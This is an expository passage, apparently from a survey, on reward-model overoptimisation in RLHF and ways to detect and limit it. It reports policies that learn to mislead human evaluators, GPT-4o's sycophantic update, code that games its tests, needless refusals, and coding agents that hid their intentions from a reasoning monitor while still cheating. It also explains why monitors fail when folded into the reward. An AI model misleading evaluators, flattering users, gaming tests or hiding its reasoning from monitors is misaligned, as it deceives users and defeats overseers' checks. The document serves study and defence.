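Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote denser code with fewer helper functions, and its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator thought of. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved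 and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute these results. They inspected the code and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. A policy trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can only learn to be persuasive. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

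Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer policy model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text. However, when they cut the passages again in the newer setup, accuracy hardly improved but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning must account for part of the difference. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming policy.

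Wen and colleagues reply in the critique's LessWrong version, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The second argument is weak for this experiment, because the human evaluators had the passage during their three minutes and the reward model received none of it. The reading results are therefore poor evidence about RLHF with a competent setup. The programming result is less affected, but about a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged the dense code that confused evaluators.

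Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and some evidence about domain experts also supports it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts questioned an AI system about scholarly papers. All of them compared its answers with the papers, but only one in ten set out to check its citations. The others found wrong citations by accident. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), legally flawed AI judgments at first looked valid even to the jury. Neither study trained a policy on the experts' verdicts, so they show that experts overlook errors but not how much training would worsen the problem.

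### One score for judges who disagree

Besides sharing a mistake, judges can disagree with each other for reasons that the data don't record. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a reason *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood. They prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the others.

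The proof needs only one fact about the fitted scores. At the scores that minimise the training loss, each response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual average win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. In symbols, if $p(a,b)$ is the share of judges who prefer $a$ to $b$,

$$\sum_b p(a,b) = \sum_b \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

The left side is the Borda count of $a$, up to a constant factor. The right side is the same increasing function of $r_a$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count always gets a higher score.

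For example, a tenant asks how to recover a deposit, and the possible answers are to sue at once, to send a formal letter and sue if that fails, or only to negotiate. Of the lawyers who compare the answers, 60% are litigators and 40% work at advice centres. The table shows how good each group believes each answer is, but the annotation form records only which of two answers a lawyer preferred.

| Answer | Litigators (60%) | Advisers (40%) | Average rating | Average win rate | Learned score |
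|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sue at once | 10 | 4 | 7.6 | 60% | 1.24 |
| Letter first | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 70% | 1.55 |
| Only negotiate | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 20% | 0 |

Suing has the highest average rating, and a 60% majority prefers it to each alternative. The reward model still scores the letter highest, because both groups prefer the letter to negotiation, while suing beats negotiation only 60% of the time. The model predicts that 42% of lawyers prefer suing to the letter, when 60% do. More comparisons wouldn't help, since the table already assumes unlimited data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count has a known weakness: it can miss an option that beats every other one head to head.

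The order of the top two answers also depends on the third. Without any comparisons involving negotiation, suing would score higher than the letter. The responses in a real dataset usually come from the reference policy or a similar one, so the relative scores of two good answers can depend on which bad answers that policy tends to produce. The litigators could also move suing into first place by falsely claiming to prefer negotiation to the letter, which would lower the letter's average win rate to 40%.

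Suppose the advisers think suing at once would be a disaster for most tenants, and rate it −15 instead of 4. Its average rating falls to 0, and the letter becomes the best answer by a wide margin. But each lawyer still ranks the answers in the same order, so every comparison comes out as before and the reward model learns the same scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many it has.

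Borda count and average utility agree if each response's ratings vary around their average in the same random way, so that disagreement is unrelated to the content of the responses. Ordinary inattention may come close to meeting this condition, but disagreement between camps of raters doesn't, because the camps disagree about particular responses. The theorem also assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared and that each response can have any score, regardless of the others' scores. Training a neural network on one response also changes its scores for similar responses, so a real reward model follows Borda count only approximately.

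Borda count tends to give less weight to extreme ratings than average utility does, so a minority with a lot at stake can lose out. But average utility isn't always the better rule because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge, giving extreme ratings full weight lets a small group with very strong views decide the outcome.

### Answers to a different question

The question annotators are asked may not be the one the developer needs answered. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this problem using Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, in which some comparisons come from annotators who looked for the more helpful response and others from annotators who looked for the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each set of comparisons and one on both. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, and counted how often each model scored the harmful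 response above a safe one.

| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Annotators in the harmlessness half were not asked about helpfulness, and a reward model trained on that half judges helpfulness no better than chance. The combined model is trained on both sets of comparisons, with no label showing which question each one answers.

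The wording of a single question can hide the same problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Repeating the question later won't reveal this if each annotator applies their own meaning consistently.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that some labels don't reflect any preference. They cite survey research from the 1960s in which people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart, and they note that well-informed people can also lack a stable opinion on a question they have never considered. In two datasets about AI responses and harm, they removed the annotators with the most inconsistent ratings. This reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings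 by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The labels therefore depend heavily on which annotators are included, but the remaining annotators aren't necessarily right, since their ratings could be consistent and still wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons between clearly better and clearly worse responses probably do capture real preferences.

Satisfaction is a particularly common substitute for the intended target. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training made empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements) more common. A tenant might similarly give top marks to reassuring advice and learn only in court that it was wrong.

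### What expert labels improve

Replacing crowdworkers with experts removes some of these errors. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares both groups' ratings of supportive messages. The median weighted kappa between crowdworkers and experts was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 measures. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn from judges who are more lenient than experts, and adding more crowdworkers wouldn't correct that.

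The developer has to verify the expertise, though. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators judged whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Student assistants with relevant training were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 69.0% for crowdworkers. Crowdworkers who described themselves as English-language experts scored 68.5%, so their self-description did not indicate higher accuracy. The platform may have given them only a vague idea of what counted as expertise.

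Experts also agree much more on some qualities than on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support answers. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how well an answer soothed the user, but 0.40 on whether it wrongly endorsed the user's view, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Wrongly endorsing a user's view is close to the sycophancy described above, so the expert labels were least reliable where a developer would need them to catch a misleading answer. Legal annotators also disagree often, and some of their disputes are about what the law requires.

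Expert time is also expensive, which leads to short reviews and small datasets, and even a lawyer makes hurried judgements when given only three minutes. By the square-root-of-log formula, a smaller dataset reduces the attainable gain surprisingly little, so fifty careful judgements may be more useful than five hundred quick ones if the quick ones share a bias. None of the studies described here tested that trade-off for legal work.

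### What help for judges can fix

Combining several judgements helps when the judges' errors are independent. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 crowdworkers checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

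The AI did worst on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, judging 60.5% correctly against 71.3% for the human majority. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the AI's search results and selected quotations raised it to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. As the raters gained practice, the search results stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help became harmful. The study therefore supports showing judges evidence but not the AI's opinion, at least for inexperienced judges and factual claims that a search can settle.

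People are also unreliable at correcting an AI judge. For *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to review the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They seldom changed their own ratings, whether the AI was right or wrong. Replacing the experts with an AI judge avoids some human weaknesses, but as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out, the reward then takes on the judge's blind spots, which a policy can learn to exploit.

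### What modelling disagreement can fix

A reward model can output a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on the mixed HH-RLHF data, then ranked each response by a value near the bottom of its distribution, so that a response one group of annotators would strongly dislike ranked low. With their better version, the harmful response won on 13.4% of trick prompts, compared with 25.1% for the standard model, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Learning a distribution didn't help by itself, because when they ranked responses by the average, the harmful response won slightly more often than with the standard model.

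This caution leads to a worse choice when the disputed answer is the best one. In the deposit example, a cautious rule would choose the letter even if suing had the highest average rating, because the advisers rate suing lower than anyone rates the letter.

Comparisons also don't say how wide the range should be. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study models that give each response an average score $r$ and a spread $s$. The predicted preference depends on

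$$\frac{r_a - r_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}$$

Doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves this ratio unchanged, so both versions fit the comparisons equally well. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two absolute labels per response, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of judges would say an answer clears the low bar and 50% the high one, the average must be 1 and the spread 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the average is 0.5 and the spread about 2. With these labels, the models predicted preferences better on four datasets whose annotators disagreed, and the policies trained on those models improved too.

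In those experiments, however, the absolute labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, not from the annotators, so any bias in those models about what counts as acceptable affects the average score. The calculation also assumes that opinions follow a bell curve. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) often finds separate clusters of opinion in datasets where several people rated the same response. A bell curve describes two opposed camps in the same way as a single group of very unsure judges, although a developer should probably treat them differently. The paper's model can represent the clusters, and it predicts more of them for responses on which the raters disagreed more.

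Even if the model identified the clusters exactly, it would only describe what judges think. If 90% of lawyers prefer a memo because they missed that it cites an overruled case, the model will show a large, confident group and a small dissenting group that is right.

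## Detecting overoptimisation when no true score exists

Gao and colleagues could measure the fall in gold reward because a model produced that reward on demand. A developer training a real policy has no gold reward to measure and has to infer a decline from indirect evidence, such as the KL divergence, a second reward model, people's judgements or separate tests.

### Reward and KL divergence

During training, developers normally plot the proxy reward and the KL divergence. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on measurement failures in AI systems, points out that both curves can look healthy throughout an overoptimised run. The reward rises because the policy is optimising it, and the training method keeps the KL divergence within its limit. Only an evaluation outside the training loop can reveal the decline in quality, and according to the paper, developers often skip it or run it only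 on the final saved copy of the policy.

A sudden jump in KL divergence is still a useful warning that a policy has collapsed into repetitive or broken text, but it is much less useful for detecting subtler changes. In the earlier deposit example, the policy came to endorse a tenant's false belief almost every time while its KL divergence stayed within 1.3 nats.

### A second reward model

A developer can also score the policy's responses with a reward model that wasn't used to train it. If the training reward rises and the second score doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting errors peculiar to the first model. This check works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

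Let $X$ be a response's true quality, $B$ an error that both models make, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ the errors that each makes alone. The scores are

$$S_1 = X + B + E_1, \qquad S_2 = X + B + E_2$$

The difference between the two models' scores is $S_1 - S_2 = E_1 - E_2$, so the shared error cancels out and disagreement between the models cannot reveal it. The table shows the effect of selecting on $S_1$ with best-of-64 sampling, assuming independent normal variables, a variance of 1 for true quality and a total error variance of 2 for each model.

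| Share of error variance in common | Gain on training model | Gain on second model | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Half | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| All | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

The second reward model measures the true gain correctly on average if it shares no error with the first. If the two models share all their error, they agree perfectly and both overstate the gain threefold. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons are probably closer to the second case, because both learn the same annotators' biases.

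Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of this in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. One defence they tested, Adv-RM, looks for responses on which reward models disagree and uses them to retrain the reward model. Ordinary PPO raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's sycophancy rate on a benchmark from 34.1% to 67.6%. With Adv-RM the rate was 47.6%, still well above the starting point. They attribute this to biases that the reward models share through their training data, though their comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

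### Human judgements and separate tests

People can judge samples from successive checkpoints, but detecting a small decline takes many judgements. Suppose the policy's true win rate against a fixed baseline falls from 60% to 55%. With $n$ judgements at each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is about $0.70/\sqrt{n}$, so the drop equals two standard errors when $n$ is about 780. Ten checkpoints would then need 7,800 judgements. If the judges were lawyers who spent ten minutes on each, that would take 1,300 hours, and the results still wouldn't reveal errors that the lawyers usually overlook.

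Tests with known answers are easier to repeat. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes running them on the policy at regular intervals, stopping training after the score falls twice in a row, and keeping the best checkpoint. The paper compares this rule with others in a simulation where 60% of the RLHF runs overoptimised and the rest kept improving.

| Rule | Overoptimised runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
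|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in test score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss stops improving | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every RLHF run at a fixed point | 100% | 64.5% |

The training loss did badly because it levelled off at a similar point in both kinds of run. But these figures come from artificial training curves that the researchers designed either to rise and then fall or to keep rising, and real runs often level off. If the test score is flat apart from random noise, any three consecutive results are in descending order one time in six, and over six tests the rule would stop the run about half the time. Stopping then does little harm, since the developer keeps the best checkpoint, but it isn't evidence of overoptimisation.

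Tests also cover only what their designers thought to include, and old test cases can become unrepresentative. One diagnostic tracks how well the proxy agrees with an independent quality measure on a fixed set of cases. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tried this kind of diagnostic on a legal model in *Better Call Reward*. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends it but warns that the proxy and the measure may still agree on the old cases after the policy has started producing different ones. A developer therefore needs new judgements on fresh samples from the current policy.

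### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

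OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of a user and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the sycophancy. Memory made it worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

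A modest change in the weights of a combined reward can change which answer scores higher. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal scores an agreeable wrong answer 0.5 below a correct one, and user ratings score it 0.8 above. The combined reward is higher for the correct answer until user ratings carry about 38% of the weight, and higher for the agreeable answer after that. Two changes to the weights can cross this threshold together even if neither would alone.

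In OpenAI's usual checks before the release, offline tests of areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares the results. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance. Expert testers who talked to the model didn't explicitly report sycophancy, but some worried about its changed tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

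OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and launched the model because users had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

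OpenAI then changed its release process:

- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy became part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who give direct feedback.

It also said that it would revise how it collects feedback, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

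The A/B test was a weak check on this update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to training. If users rate agreement highly, a more agreeable model scores well on both the test and the new reward. The only warning came from the testers' impressions, which had a different source.

The case is less clear as evidence of overoptimisation in the strict sense. OpenAI's explanation concerns the mixture of rewards, not the length of training, and includes no curves of reward against quality. The case most directly illustrates the gap between users' approval and what OpenAI wanted.

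### Outliers inside the reward model

A reward model computes many internal numbers before it produces a score, and these can differ between responses that have the same score. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses these numbers as an early signal of overoptimisation. Its reward model compresses each response into a narrow internal summary, called an information bottleneck. Training rewards the summary for predicting which response annotators preferred and penalises it for keeping anything else about the text.

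In a plot of these summaries, responses from the reference policy formed a compact cloud. Most of the responses that GPT-4 had labelled as overoptimised, for reasons such as excessive caution or repetitive text, lay far outside it. The paper's index groups the optimised policy's responses into clusters and adds up each cluster's distance from the nearest reference response, weighted by the cluster's size. In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

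In a later version, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with a significance test. If $s$ is a response's summary, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the reference policy's summaries, the squared distance is

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

Mahalanobis distance, $D$, is measured in standard deviations, so a departure of a given size counts for more in a direction where reference responses vary little. With two uncorrelated dimensions, a response two standard deviations out in both has $D^2 = 8$, and about 1.8% of reference responses would lie at least that far out. A response three standard deviations out in one dimension and one in the other has $D^2 = 10$, which only 0.7% would reach. The test flags a response if fewer than 1% of reference responses would lie at least as far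 out, so it flags only the second. The share of responses flagged measures how severe the overoptimisation is. In experiments with four language models, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

Both studies compare plots of the signal with GPT-4's labels, which is weaker evidence than a measured error rate. The method also depends on the bottleneck, because outliers in an ordinary reward model didn't reliably match overoptimised responses. It tests one response at a time, so it can miss a change in how often a behaviour occurs. If the reference policy already endorses a tenant's mistake in 20% of answers, an endorsement isn't an outlier, and a policy that endorses the mistake in 93% of answers could go undetected.

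### Training a detector against a cheating policy

Adversarial Reward Auditing (Beigi et al.) trains a detector on examples of cheating generated for that purpose. One language model, the Hacker, learns to earn a high proxy reward without being detected. A small network, the Auditor, takes the reward model's last internal layer as input and estimates whether a response is genuine. Training alternates between the two, so the Auditor learns from increasingly well-disguised exploits.

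Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good, so the method filters for likely exploits. For each prompt, it takes the direction in the reward model's internal space from the answer annotators rejected to the one they preferred. The Hacker's answer counts as a likely exploit if it outscores the preferred answer and lies in a different direction from the rejected answer than the preferred one does. Its suspicion score is the amount by which it outscores the preferred answer, multiplied by one minus the alignment between the two directions. For example, if the preferred answer scores 2 and the Hacker's answer scores 4, an alignment of 0.9 gives a suspicion score of 0.2, and an alignment of 0.2 gives 1.6.

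Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with a high proxy reward. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Score | Genuine responses | Exploitative responses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

They also measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine response. Guessing gives 0.5. The Auditor's AUC averaged 0.82 across sycophancy, excessive length and code that games its tests. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length detected the other with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 when transferring to or from code gaming. A developer therefore can't count on the Auditor to detect a kind of exploit it wasn't trained on.

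Elsewhere the paper gives error rates of 4% to 9%. These can't come from the same test as the average AUC, because a detector with error rates that low would have an AUC of at least 0.85 on every task. Even at those rates, the Auditor would raise many false alarms early in training. If 5% of responses are exploits and the Auditor performs as it does on sycophancy (6.8% false positives and 8.6% misses), only about 41% of the responses it flags are exploits.

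### Reconstructing the reward after training

An outside auditor may have no access to the reward model, but the method in *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) needs only responses from the policy before and after RLHF.

The first step is to train a new network to pick out the optimised policy's response from a set that also contains four from the reference policy. To do this well, the network has to give high scores to the responses that RLHF made more common. In theory, its score for a response approaches the log-ratio of probabilities that DPO uses to express a reward in terms of the policy, plus a constant.

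Next, a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, splits this score into contributions from each feature. One feature might respond to repeated caveats and another to refusals. Finally, the researchers take a few hundred responses already labelled as exploitative and look for features that contribute more than two standard deviations above their normal amount. The total contribution of these features serves as the detector.

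For five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and original scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The next table compares the detector's AUC with that of the proxy reward and of simple rules designed for each problem.

| Type of exploit | Proxy reward | Simple rule | IR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimisation against a known reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
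| Needless refusals | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The abstract reports a precision above 90%, meaning that over 90% of flagged cases are correct. In the detection results, average precision across thresholds is 0.78 to 0.84, so precision could exceed 90% only at a strict threshold that misses more exploits.

IR³ runs after the developer has already trained the flawed policy. It also needs the 100 to 500 labelled examples, so somebody must already know what the exploit looks like. In the GPT-4o case, testers who only felt that something was off couldn't have supplied those examples.

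### Why a monitor has to stay separate

The Auditor and the outlier test both read the reward model's internal features, so they can only use distinctions that the reward model has learned. They can flag a response that scores high but has unusual internal features. But if the model doesn't represent whether a court has overruled a case, a detector built on it can't flag a memo for relying on an overruled case. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their Auditor may miss failures that come from flaws in the preference data. A monitor for those failures needs another source of information, such as a legal database or experts who didn't label the training data.

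An initially independent monitor can also lose its value if the developer adds its output to the reward. For example, suppose 5% of the reference policy's responses are exploits and a monitor misses 9% of them. The developer gives a reward of 1 to exploits the monitor misses and 0 to all other responses, including the exploits it catches. With a KL penalty of strength 0.2, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each missed exploit by $e^5$, about 148, before rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1.

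| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits the monitor catches | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Exploits the monitor misses | 0.45% | 40% |

The monitor reports an improvement while the true share of exploits rises from 5% to 43%, because training favours whatever the monitor overlooks.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues had a model read the written reasoning of coding agents to detect cheating. This worked better than watching the agents' actions alone. But when they included the monitor in the training objective, the agents learned to leave their intentions out of their reasoning and continued to cheat.

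Using a signal only to decide when to stop training puts much less optimisation pressure on it than rewarding every response with it, since the developer chooses among perhaps ten checkpoints. That choice still favours checkpoints that scored well by luck, so the final evaluation needs a measure that wasn't used to make it. In their second study, Miao and colleagues also used their distance measure as a training penalty, and the policies trained with it had the lowest share of outliers. This is weak evidence of quality, because the penalty directly reduces that share. GPT-4's comparisons of the same policies are better evidence, because they weren't part of the reward.

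## Methods that limit overoptimisation

A developer who suspects overoptimisation can keep the policy closer to the reference policy, rely less on the reward model's scores, replace the reward model as the policy changes, or make each training update less sensitive to the reward model's errors. Researchers have mostly tested these methods against gold models, so the results measure how well each method keeps a policy in line with a known standard.

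### Keeping the policy close to the reference policy

The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied its strength for a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the gold reward settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. In the illustrative reinforcement-learning curve with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold gain peaks at 1.36. This finding implies that a well-chosen penalty can keep the policy near that peak, but no penalty can raise it.

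The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without improving the true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the growth of the KL divergence, and it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they don't know why.

Setting the strength is hard without a gold reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), the gold reward collapsed with a coefficient of 0.001. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), a coefficient of 0.2 prevented overoptimisation of a single reward model but left the policy with a much lower gold reward. The rule that ties the KL budget to the number of comparisons helps to adjust a limit that already works,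 but it doesn't provide an initial limit.

### A different measure of distance

KL divergence may also be the wrong distance to limit. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the proxy and true rewards are correlated in the situations the reference policy normally meets. One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence a larger number of human drivers. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. Optimising speed hard broke this correlation and made commutes worse than under the reference policy.

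They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the two policies' *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state. A short derivation shows where such a bound comes from. Let $T$ and $P$ be the true and proxy rewards, rescaled so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let $r$ be their correlation. Let $w$ be the ratio of the optimised policy's frequency to the reference policy's for each state and action. The χ² divergence is

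$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[(w-1)^2]$$

The proxy reward splits into $P = rT + N$, where $N$ is uncorrelated with $T$ and has variance $1 - r^2$. The optimised policy's gain in any quantity is the reference average of that quantity times $w - 1$, so

$$\Delta_P = r\,\Delta_T + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[(w-1)N]$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives

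$$\Delta_T \ge \frac{\Delta_P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, a policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward at a χ² divergence of 1 must gain at least half a standard deviation of true reward. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² divergence of 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward is no longer guaranteed to improve.

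Penalising the χ² divergence also prevents the failure that Kwa and colleagues found with the KL penalty. In their heavy-tailed example, as the errors become rarer and larger, the average proxy reward rises elevenfold while the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003 nats. Over the same three policies, the χ² divergence rises from about 10,000 to 100 million because it squares the ratio $w$, so a penalty on it would rule those policies out.

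Measuring how often a policy visits each state matters most for agents. Suppose an agent works for 1,000 steps, and the reference policy takes a risky route at the first step 1% of the time. An optimised agent always takes that route, then acts exactly as the reference policy would in the same state. The KL divergence between their actions is 4.6 nats at the first step and zero afterwards, an average of less than 0.005 nats per step. Yet the optimised agent spends almost all its time in states that the reference policy rarely reaches. For a language model that writes a single answer, the finished text contains every step, so the main change is replacing KL with χ².

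Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalising divergence in occupancy with penalising divergence in action probabilities on traffic, pandemic control, blood-glucose control and RLHF. The occupancy penalty gave a higher true reward in all four. In some settings they struggled to find an action penalty that prevented reward hacking and still allowed a meaningful improvement. The χ² version was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty than the KL version and often reached a higher true reward.

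The method estimates the occupancy divergence with another trained network, which can make errors. The guarantee also depends on $r$, which a developer can measure only with trustworthy judgements of the reference policy's behaviour. If the proxy and the intended target are uncorrelated on that behaviour, no penalty of this kind guarantees an improvement.

### Averaging and distrusting reward models

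A developer can also leave the policy unconstrained but discount scores that look unreliable. The most common way to find such scores is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that score the same response. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), and the average minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation). The example below uses five reward models and a multiple of 0.5, the value that worked best in their experiments.

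| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 6.0 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Lowest score | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Average minus 0.5 × variance | 2.0 | 0.8 |

One reward model wildly overrates answer B. The average still picks B, but the two cautious rules pick A.

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold reward over that of single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious rule for combining the ensemble's scores led to any overoptimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

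With PPO, the cautious rules alone only reduced overoptimisation, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further before the reward model's errors did harm, which early stopping can't do.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also found that ensembles beat single reward models but did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors. The table shows how much shared errors matter. It gives the gain in true quality from best-of-64 sampling on an ensemble's average score, using the previous section's variances of 1 for true quality and 2 for each reward model's total error.

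| Share of error variance in common | One model | Five models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Half | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| All | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the reward models in an ensemble share half their error variance, five of them capture most of the possible benefit, and adding more can't remove the shared error.

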